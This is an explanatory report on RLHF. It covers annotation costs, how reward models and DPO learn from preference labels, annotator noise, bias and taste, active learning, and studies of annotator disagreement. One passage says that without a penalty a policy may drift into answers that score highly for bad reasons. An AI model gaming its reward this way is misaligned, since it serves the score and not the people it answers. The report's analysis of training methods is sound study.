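# Annotation cost and annotator bias in human feedback for training AI models, and active learning as a remedy

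## How human preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train the model to give more of the kind of answer annotators tend to pick. Good labels are slow and expensive to collect, and the model learns any biases the annotators share along with their good judgment. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons for people to label, is a proposed way to spend less, but spending less would not necessarily reduce the bias.

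Developers ask people to compare answers because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good one. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early success at OpenAI, which hired about 40 contractors and trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on their example answers and preference labels. Annotators then preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

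### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is good to check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, without the annotator's reason. The annotator may have preferred the correct name, the polite caveat or the length, and a model trained on the label can learn to favor any of them.

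Some developers put much more work into each label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five annotators score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justify the score in a sentence or two. They kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. They excluded ties when training the reward model. More than 6,400 annotators contributed to about 40,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by having annotators rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

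Developers then fit a reward model. They usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

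$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance that the annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that annotators made come out as probable as possible. The loss for one label is

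$$-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, the annotator's choice of Ramaphosa adds 0.31 to the loss. The opposite choice would have added 1.31. Training lowers the total loss over all labels, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than a label that agrees with them.

### From scores to a trained policy

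In RLHF, the policy is the language model that will talk to users. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from the starting model, because the scores are trustworthy only for answers similar to those that annotators compared. Without the penalty, the policy may drift into answers that score highly for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage with no new human labels, so the result depends heavily on how the reward model generalises from the annotators' earlier choices.

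Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best policy under the penalised objective has a known form. Rearranging that form gives the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in terms of the policy itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

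Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so the last term cancels and the remaining terms can be substituted directly into the loss above. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model or generating new answers during training. It still relies on the same labels and Bradley–Terry assumption, so the annotators' habits affect the policy with either method.

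Labels also become less useful as models change. Lambert recommends comparing answers from the current family of models, because each model has its own patterns of writing and a reward model works best on the patterns it has seen. A developer therefore has to keep buying new labels, and a substantial round of collection costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

### Noise, bias and taste

Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats the other 27% as chance. Some of it surely is, but disagreement also has other sources, which behave quite differently when a developer buys more labels.

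Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a scheme from survey research to separate these sources, and their invented examples make the distinction easy to see. An annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, out of tiredness or distraction. That is annotator noise. An annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and fractures as false, every time. That is annotator bias, a steady pull on the label by something other than the quality in question. And two people who must say whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive give opposite answers, stick to them, and are both right by their own standards. That is a difference of taste. (The scheme also allows for items that are hard for everybody.)

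Now suppose annotators compare a short correct answer with a long one that contains an error. With noise alone, each annotator means to choose the correct answer but slips 30% of the time. With bias, length impresses the annotators, and each of them picks the long answer 60% of the time. The chance that a majority of the labels favours the wrong answer is then:

| Labels on the pair | Noise only | Shared bias towards length |
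|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove bias. If anything, it does harm, because the developer becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer. Hiring more annotators may cancel out biases that differ from person to person, but not a bias they all share.

Differences in taste can produce the same numbers as bias, but with a different meaning. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in neat rhyming couplets and one looser, and asks which is better. If 60% of people always prefer the couplets and 40% always prefer the other poem, then with enough labels the fitted gap settles at 0.41 in favour of the couplets, the same as for the long wrong answer above. Nobody could tell from the labels alone which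 gap came from taste and which from bias. Training then moves the model's poems towards couplets for everyone, including the 40% who prefer the looser poem.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which seriously harms the students who need it. The paper also proves that when annotators conflict and data are unlimited, the reward model converges to ranking answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

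That average depends on which answers the developer happened to sample, a weakness that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) examine at length in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, A comes first, because 60% of annotators prefer it to B. When annotators' preferences differ, active learning can therefore affect which answer ranks first, because it selects the comparisons.

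Real labels do not always fit this split into noise, bias and taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels reflect no preference at all, because people who have to choose will do so even without a preference. In two feedback datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being random noise. When they dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

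A developer can partly separate the sources with repeated labels from people whose identity or group is recorded. Chew and colleagues tested their scheme on a dataset of 500 items in which four annotators labelled every item and, two months later, judged their own and each other's labels again. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that filters out annotators' mistakes while keeping disagreement between groups. Neither method works on a dataset with one anonymous label per pair. Unfortunately, repeat labels are an obvious thing to cut when a developer wants to collect fewer labels.

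### The active learning loop

The baseline that active learning has to beat is random selection, in which annotators label comparisons drawn at random. Many of those labels change little, because the reward model already predicts them with confidence. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that "not all pairs of responses are equally important", and so does the rest of this literature. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, lay out the procedure in five steps, which they repeat for one batch of prompts after another:

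1. Generate several answers to each prompt.
2. Predict a score for each answer, along with an estimate of how uncertain that score is.
3. Choose a pair of answers to compare.
4. Obtain a preference label for the pair.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

The uncertainty in step 2 comes from an ensemble of several small networks, built on one shared language model, that all score the same answer. Their average serves as the score and their spread as the uncertainty. The spread is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part that more labels would remove. More labels would not remove disagreements over taste. Votes on the goldfish poems will stay almost evenly split however many people vote, so an algorithm that simply chose the closest comparisons would keep paying for more votes on them.

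Step 3 needs an acquisition function, a rule that rates each candidate comparison by how useful its label should be, so that the algorithm can choose the highest-rated one. Different rules can choose different pairs from the same estimates. For example, answer A might have an estimated score of 2.0 ± 0.2, answer B 1.8 ± 1.0, and answer C −1.0 ± 0.2. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested, chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible outcomes. That pair is A and B, since B could turn out clearly better or clearly worse than A. Their own rule, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair in which one answer might plausibly beat the other by the most, which is B and C. They designed it that way because earlier work suggested that wide gaps in quality make good training material for the policy. A label can therefore be useful for estimating the scores precisely or for training the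 policy, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other.

The loop can also update the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind process prompts in batches of 64. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, an annotator compares two of them, and both the reward model and the policy are updated before the next batch. Each comparison therefore uses answers from the latest policy. The annotator was another AI model, as in the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues.

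### Choosing prompts, pairs or people

The five steps above select answer pairs for a given set of prompts, but a developer can also select the prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule that first selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then selects answer pairs by the gap between their reward scores. The choice of prompts determines which subjects people judge, and the choice of pairs determines which differences between answers they compare. Either choice could leave a bias in place. If a reward model already scores longer answers higher with little uncertainty, an algorithm that looks for uncertain pairs may never select the ones that could correct it.

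*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) selects both the comparison to label and the person who labels it. Each annotator has a reliability number for each subject area, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 1, an annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time at reliability 2, 62% at reliability 0.5, and 50% at reliability 0. This is a sensible way to deal with noise, because legal questions can go to someone who knows law. But the model assumes that everyone shares one true set of scores and differs only in how closely they follow it, so it can't represent bias or taste. Someone with firm but unusual preferences would probably look unreliable, and the algorithm would send that person fewer questions.

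Two questions remain. The first is how many human labels a developer can save, measured against a fair baseline of random selection. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional method that used 200,000, but none of those labels came from a person, and only part of the gain came from choosing comparisons well. The second is what happens to annotator bias when the same training depends on fewer human judgments, made on questions that an algorithm picked.

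## What published records show about the cost of labels

How much money active learning could save depends on what labels cost, but hardly anyone publishes a price per label. Research papers usually give the number of labels, and the companies that supply annotators talk to journalists about their revenue, so outsiders have to estimate the price from figures like these.

The number of comparisons collected grew quickly in the early years of RLHF. For InstructGPT in 2022, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which makes somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). In the same year Anthropic used about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, which it bought from crowd workers on online marketplaces (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from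 Human Feedback*, 2022). A year later Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

Developers have become less open since then. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent public collections come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

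### The price of one label

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed practising lawyers as they chose between two pieces of legal work written by an AI model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take 3,200 hours and cost $64,000 in annotators' pay at $20 an hour, $160,000 at $50 and $480,000 at $150.

Customers pay a good deal more for each labeled pair than one annotator earns for judging it. Many developers want several people to judge each pair (Wang and colleagues used three to five), and the vendor that recruits and manages the annotators takes a share. At Mercor, one of the largest vendors, about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese-language summary of financial documents that The Information obtained. At that rate, customers are charged $1.50 for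 each dollar of contractor pay. Mercor's competitor Handshake (2026) says in a job advertisement that it pays out about $60 million a month on revenue of roughly $1 billion a year, which is about 72%.

Then there are the labels that nobody uses. Lambert warns buyers to expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, but gives no percentage. The last row of this table assumes that the developer discards a fifth of everything:

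| Cost of 100,000 comparisons | $20 an hour | $50 an hour | $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per pair | $64,000 | $160,000 | $480,000 |
| Three judgments per pair | $192,000 | $480,000 | $1,440,000 |
| With the vendor's share | $288,000 | $720,000 | $2,160,000 |
| With a fifth discarded and replaced | $360,000 | $900,000 | $2,700,000 |

On these assumptions, a usable pair costs between $3.60 and $27, compared with $0.64 to $4.80 for a single judgment at cost. Repeat judgments are the largest added expense.

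Lambert writes that a smaller contract is worth around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the early batches serve mainly to calibrate the work. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Sometimes it doesn't, and an inexperienced team ends up collecting the last batches on answers from models it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that is never used in a final model. At the table's prices, $500,000 would buy about 139,000 usable pairs from annotators paid $20 an hour, or about 18,500 from those paid $150.

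### JudgmentBench: comparisons against rubrics

The 1.92-minute figure comes from an unusual dataset and needs careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether pairwise comparisons or rubrics work better for asking experts about quality. A rubric is a written list of criteria that add points to an answer or deduct them.

Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms bill for, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to complete each task at three levels, showing "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" performance on six qualities, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. This gave the researchers an intended order to test the two methods against, without using either method to define quality. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results would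 not depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven came from two large US firms and worked pro bono; the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. Each lawyer alternated between comparing and scoring. On one task, the lawyer saw three versions, one from each level, and judged all three possible pairs. On the next, the lawyer scored three versions against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The dataset has 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

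Comparisons matched the intended order much better than rubric scores did. Individual lawyers preferred the version from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the higher level first 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half (guessing would give 50%). The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task. The rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, then averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker than rubric scores, which took a median of 4.73 minutes each. Rubrics did worse partly because versions from different levels got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criterion-level checks.

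Unfortunately, the better work was also longer: in 99.3% of the original comparisons, the longer version came from the higher level. A lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored more than 30 percentage points higher than the actual lawyers did.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons that they had made before. The excellent version stayed as it was. Claude rewrote the weaker one so that it was now the longer of the two, by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers had chosen the excellent version 70.3% of the time, and after the switch they chose it only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage over chance into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that covers everything else:

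$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about 66% of the preference advantage is associated with length. The remaining third is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%. The split also assumes that the rewriting changed only length, which is doubtful because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and padding may make a weak memo worse.

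When length is balanced, however, the estimated success rate of comparisons falls to 57%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of judgments, and the rubric scores may also have benefited from length, so this doesn't show that the methods are equal, but it makes the headline gap look much less secure. Pooling judgments doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't cancel out a shared preference for long documents.

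The speed of the comparisons may have the same cause. In half of the pairs, the two versions differed by roughly 600 words or more. At 250 words a minute, reading the difference alone would take longer than the median comparison took. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. The lawyers may instead have been fast because each version appeared in two of the three pairs, so by the third comparison they had already read everything. In ordinary RLHF data, both answers are usually new to the annotator, which would make the comparison slower.

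Another reason to think 1.92 minutes is too low for a budget is that total cost depends on the mean, and a few slow judgments can pull the mean well above the median. The lawyers spent 242 hours in total, or about 4.8 minutes per judgment across both methods, even after the researchers excluded recorded times of more than half an hour. The midpoint between the two medians is 3.3 minutes. However, most prompts in a general preference dataset don't involve pages of legal analysis, so they may take less time to judge. The table above is best read as an illustration of how the parts of the cost multiply.

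Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for those at the partner firms and $125 for those from Snorkel AI. The rates are imputed because much of the work was unpaid. The median comparison costs $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one, and the median rubric score costs $9.85 and $79.

### Experts and rubrics in training

Few crowd workers could have done that job, which is one reason developers now hire more specialists. Any careful reader could judge many of the answers in early RLHF, but once models could draft contracts and discuss treatments, a generalist would have struggled to spot the mistakes. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, discussed the move from "generalist" to "expert" labelling as a business opportunity on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast. Handshake began as a job site for students and graduates, and could recruit from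 the people already on it. Sacra, an investor-research site, counts 500,000 PhDs and 3 million master's students in Handshake's network and puts pay for specialised work at $100 to $125 an hour.

That is five or six times the lowest rate in the table above. Active learning would have to cut the number of labels by at least 80% to offset the move from $20 annotators to $100 ones.

The kind of judgment developers buy is also changing. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, an expert writes the criteria for a prompt, an AI grader checks each new answer against them, and the score becomes the reward. Yang and colleagues cite work in which this approach trained models to follow instructions better than reward models trained on preferences did. If a policy starts producing strange answers, the developer can also look up which criterion rewarded them, whereas a preference label records only which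 answer was chosen.

The median times in JudgmentBench don't show whether rubrics or comparisons are cheaper for training. The lawyers in JudgmentBench applied existing rubrics, whereas in training a machine applies the rubric and the human cost is in writing it. If an expert needs an hour to write a rubric, the same expert could instead make 31 comparisons in that time, at 1.92 minutes each. The rubric can then grade thousands of answers to its prompt at no further human cost, but it is useless for other prompts. A reward model trained on the 31 comparisons can also score new answers without further human work, and it applies what it has learned to other prompts, including any bias toward longer answers.

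Developers can save the expert's time by having a language model write the rubric from a reference answer. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the research assumes these rubrics are about as informative as those written by experts. The evidence for this comes from fields with unusually clean reference answers, and they doubt that it carries over to fields where experts disagree about the right answer.

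JudgmentBench gives reason to be cautious about rubrics even when experts write them. If the criteria miss what makes one memo better than another, automated grading will repeat the omission at every step of training. However, Yang and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show which kind of supervision produces the better policy.

### The companies that sell human data

Vendors' revenue is the most visible record of spending, and it has grown quickly. Mercor's gross revenue was $10 million two years before July 2026 (Hornstein, *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that it was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the revenue from that half-year came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind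 products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put annualized revenue above $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

Handshake started selling AI training data only in 2025. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* put the annualized revenue of that business at nearly $1 billion in April 2026, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI, a vendor that grew without venture capital, had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Moreau (2026) in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, though that figure is less well sourced than the others.

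"Annualized" revenue usually means one recent month multiplied by twelve, which gives a fast-growing company a higher figure than a longer period would. Doubling Mercor's first-half revenue instead would give $1.2 billion a year. "Gross" revenue includes money passed on to annotators, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained when Mercor was reporting $450 million. Gross revenue is the right number for estimating what customers spend, though it is less useful to investors.

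Published figures for the same company can also differ widely. Sacra projected that Handshake's AI business would reach an annual rate of nearly $100 million at the end of 2025, and The Information's figure for January is more than five times that. It seems more likely that one of the estimates was wrong than that the business grew that much within weeks.

The counts of people are even less reliable. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Two-thirds of the first half's revenue is about $410 million, or about $80 per expert, so most of them must have earned little or nothing in that time. Handshake's advertisement gives a more informative figure of over 30,000 people paid each month. They receive about $2,000 each on average, equivalent to 20 hours of work at $100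 an hour.

### Do labels cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the cost of labelling with the cost of computing. For labelling, they added up the estimated 2024 revenue of the major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported computing costs of well-known models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was 3.1 times the computing total.

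The two totals aren't comparable, though the result is striking and useful as a first attempt. The first total covers everything the vendors sold to anyone, including written answers, test questions and work for customers who have nothing to do with language models, such as makers of self-driving cars. These sales inflate the total, while leaving out annotators whom developers employ directly lowers it. The second total covers only the final training run of each of a handful of models.

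Zhu and Kang state that they count only the marginal cost of compute, which excludes earlier research and the building of data centres. But a developer that wants a frontier model also has to pay for experiments and failed runs. If all of this training compute, including the final runs, costs more than 3.1 times as much as the final runs alone, then compute costs more than labels.

Their growth figure is harder to accept. They say labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, whose annual revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But they also quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024. If the whole market had grown 88-fold, Scale's 2023 revenue would have been very small, and a company of Mercor's size could hardly have moved the total that much.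 The 88 looks like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, weighted equally regardless of company size.

Mercor's $100 million is also from the wrong year. SiliconANGLE dates that rate to March 2025, and Hornstein's account suggests revenue closer to $10 million in 2024. Correcting this barely changes the ratio of 3.1, because Scale's revenue is so much larger. Even if Zhu and Kang entered the full $100 million for 2024, replacing it with $10 million would lower their total by less than a tenth.

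They support the estimate with two case studies, both of models trained by reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training items | Assumed labelling cost at $100 each | Training compute | Price per item at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | about 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

The $100 per item is an assumption. For MiniMax-M1, it is the cost of having a person label an item, but Zhu and Kang note that the data could instead have come from another model. The $14 million is therefore hypothetical, and the developer may not have spent it. Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than compute at a tenth of the assumed price. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much further the price could fall before labels and compute cost the same.

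A price of $100 buys 48 minutes of a specialist's time at $125 an hour, which seems reasonable for writing a difficult problem with an answer that a computer can check. Both models trained on problems of this sort. The same price would be far too much for a preference label. A median comparison in JudgmentBench costs $4 at the same hourly rate, and at $4 per item the MiniMax data would cost $560,000, about as much as the compute.

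### The share that buys preference labels

No vendor or developer publishes the share of spending that goes to preference labels, which is the most important number for judging what active learning is worth. A lawyer might compare two answers and then write a rubric on the same platform, and the revenue from both tasks is reported in one figure. Lambert says the main other use of human data today is having people write prompts and difficult tasks, and that outsiders don't know how developers balance human preference labels against AI ones.

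Preference labels appear to be a shrinking part of the business. Mercor's latest announcements are about evaluations and training environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a company that builds such environments. Mercor's $2 billion in revenue is therefore not a measure of demand for comparisons, whose share could be half or a twentieth.

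Even when that share is known, fewer labels would not mean proportionally lower costs. An algorithm that looks for informative comparisons may well pick difficult ones. If active learning halved the number of labels in the $900,000 dataset in the table above, but each took 50% longer, the cost would fall to $675,000, a saving of a quarter. Writing the instructions, training the annotators and running the contract cost roughly the same either way.

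Delivery times are another obstacle. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 labels meant more than 300 rounds. If a vendor delivered labels once a week, that would take about six years. A developer could instead connect annotators directly to the training system and keep them on call, but it would have to pay them to wait. Larger batches avoid the wait, but the algorithm then chooses most comparisons with an out-of-date reward model.

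## What studies of annotators show about disagreement and bias

Studies in which several people judge the same pair of answers show that random mistakes cause only part of the disagreement among annotators. If they were the only cause, developers could solve the problem by buying more labels, and price would be the only obstacle.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are public preference datasets whose creators at first published only the combined verdict on each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes in *Diverging Preferences*. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

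Those numbers overstate how much annotators' preferences differ, because some disagreement comes from random mistakes. If four annotators had exactly the same preferences but each made a mistake 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would still contain at least one dissenting vote. Mistakes are less likely to explain strong disagreements, such as the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which one annotator significantly preferred one answer and another significantly preferred the other.

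Few people who train on HelpSteer2 will notice any of this, because the original public release leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

### The item, the person or the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three computer science students on a graduate course judged the answers, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student did this twice, at different times, once by rating single answers from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better of two. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

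When choosing between answers, the two students gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs and picked opposite answers on 19%. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the ratings instead, the figures were 54% and 14%. This experiment does not support the common assumption among developers that people agree more easily on comparisons than on ratings.

The students also disagreed with themselves. Between the two formats, a student's verdict on a pair stayed the same only 60% of the time and reversed 12% of the time. Verdicts therefore differed about as often between formats as between students, although outright reversals were less common between formats. No student did the same format twice, so some of the changes may have come from tiredness or a change of mind rather than the format.

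Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everybody, because the pairs that caused large disagreements in one format mostly didn't in the other (the overlap was 25%). This conclusion seems too strong. Each pair got only two votes, so a pair that divides people evenly will get matching votes half the time, and can easily look clear in one format and ambiguous in the other. The overlap was also higher than the 10% to 15% or so expected by chance, which means that disagreement does depend on the item.

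Their comparison of "annotators" was also limited to the students and language models, and did not include different kinds of people.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which annotators diverged to find out why. In one HelpSteer2 example, the model was told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. It described itself as a robust and scalable server in one answer, and showed a command prompt and waited for input in the other. Both are reasonable readings of a vague request. In a MultiPref example, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

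Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages below overlap. MultiPref annotators also disagreed fairly often about whether a model should refuse to answer some questions, such as one about physically disciplining a pet.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
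| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the language | 10% | 10% |

The samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check them. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to those 50 and agreed only moderately well. They also had to infer the causes from the answers, since they didn't interview the annotators.

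Zhang and colleagues take the table as evidence that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error. That's probably right for formatting and poems. Disagreement about length is harder to interpret, because tastes vary but annotators can also share a bias towards long answers, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to. A dataset can easily contain both, and a count of disagreements captures only the differences in taste.

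### How accurate a reward model can be

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any reward model can predict their labels. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer the more popular answer in a pair, a perfect model would always predict that answer and match a randomly chosen annotator with probability $q$. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$.

Averaging over all pairs gives an agreement rate $A$ and a best possible accuracy $C$. They are related by

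$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

OpenAI's contractors in 2022 agreed about 73% of the time, so the best possible accuracy on their labels is between 73% and 84%. The published figures for the students imply nearly the same agreement, about 72%, excluding pairs on which either student had no preference.

Where the limit falls in that range depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. It is 84% if every pair divides people 84 to 16, and 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The distribution also affects whether a developer gains from paying for more votes per pair. In the first case, a majority of three annotators picks the popular answer 93% of the time, so majority labels are more predictable than single ones. In the second, the majority on evenly split pairs is random, so the limit stays at 73%.

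The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained in the usual way predicted individual labels with 65% to 68% accuracy. Two larger public reward models, tested on MultiPref, managed 64% and 65%. Those scores look poor next to 100%, but the limit for these datasets is probably well below 84%. Agreement there was low on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect: 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, against 0.43 for the students' comparisons. (The scales and the number of options differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

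A reward model that predicts annotators' choices as accurately as the limit allows isn't necessarily good, because it can reach that accuracy by learning the mistakes annotators share.

### Who gives the labels

About 40 contractors supplied OpenAI's early labels, far too few to represent any broader population. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collects ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of Britain and the United States. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the rater's survey, so anyone can check whether different groups want different answers, which ordinary preference datasets rarely allow.

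PRISM deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and it steered them towards controversial and value-laden subjects. Its data are therefore useful for finding differences between groups, but are a poor basis for estimating how large those differences are in general. People who disagree about abortion may still agree about which of two Python functions works. PRISM also probably has few participants from each country outside Britain and America, and it has none who don't speak English.

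Studies of other labelling tasks give reason to expect differences between groups of annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review earlier studies in which annotators' beliefs and identities affected what they labelled as toxic. They also cite work showing that language datasets and models most closely match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If a vendor recruits mainly from one such group, its annotators may agree closely with one another even though users from other groups would have chosen differently.

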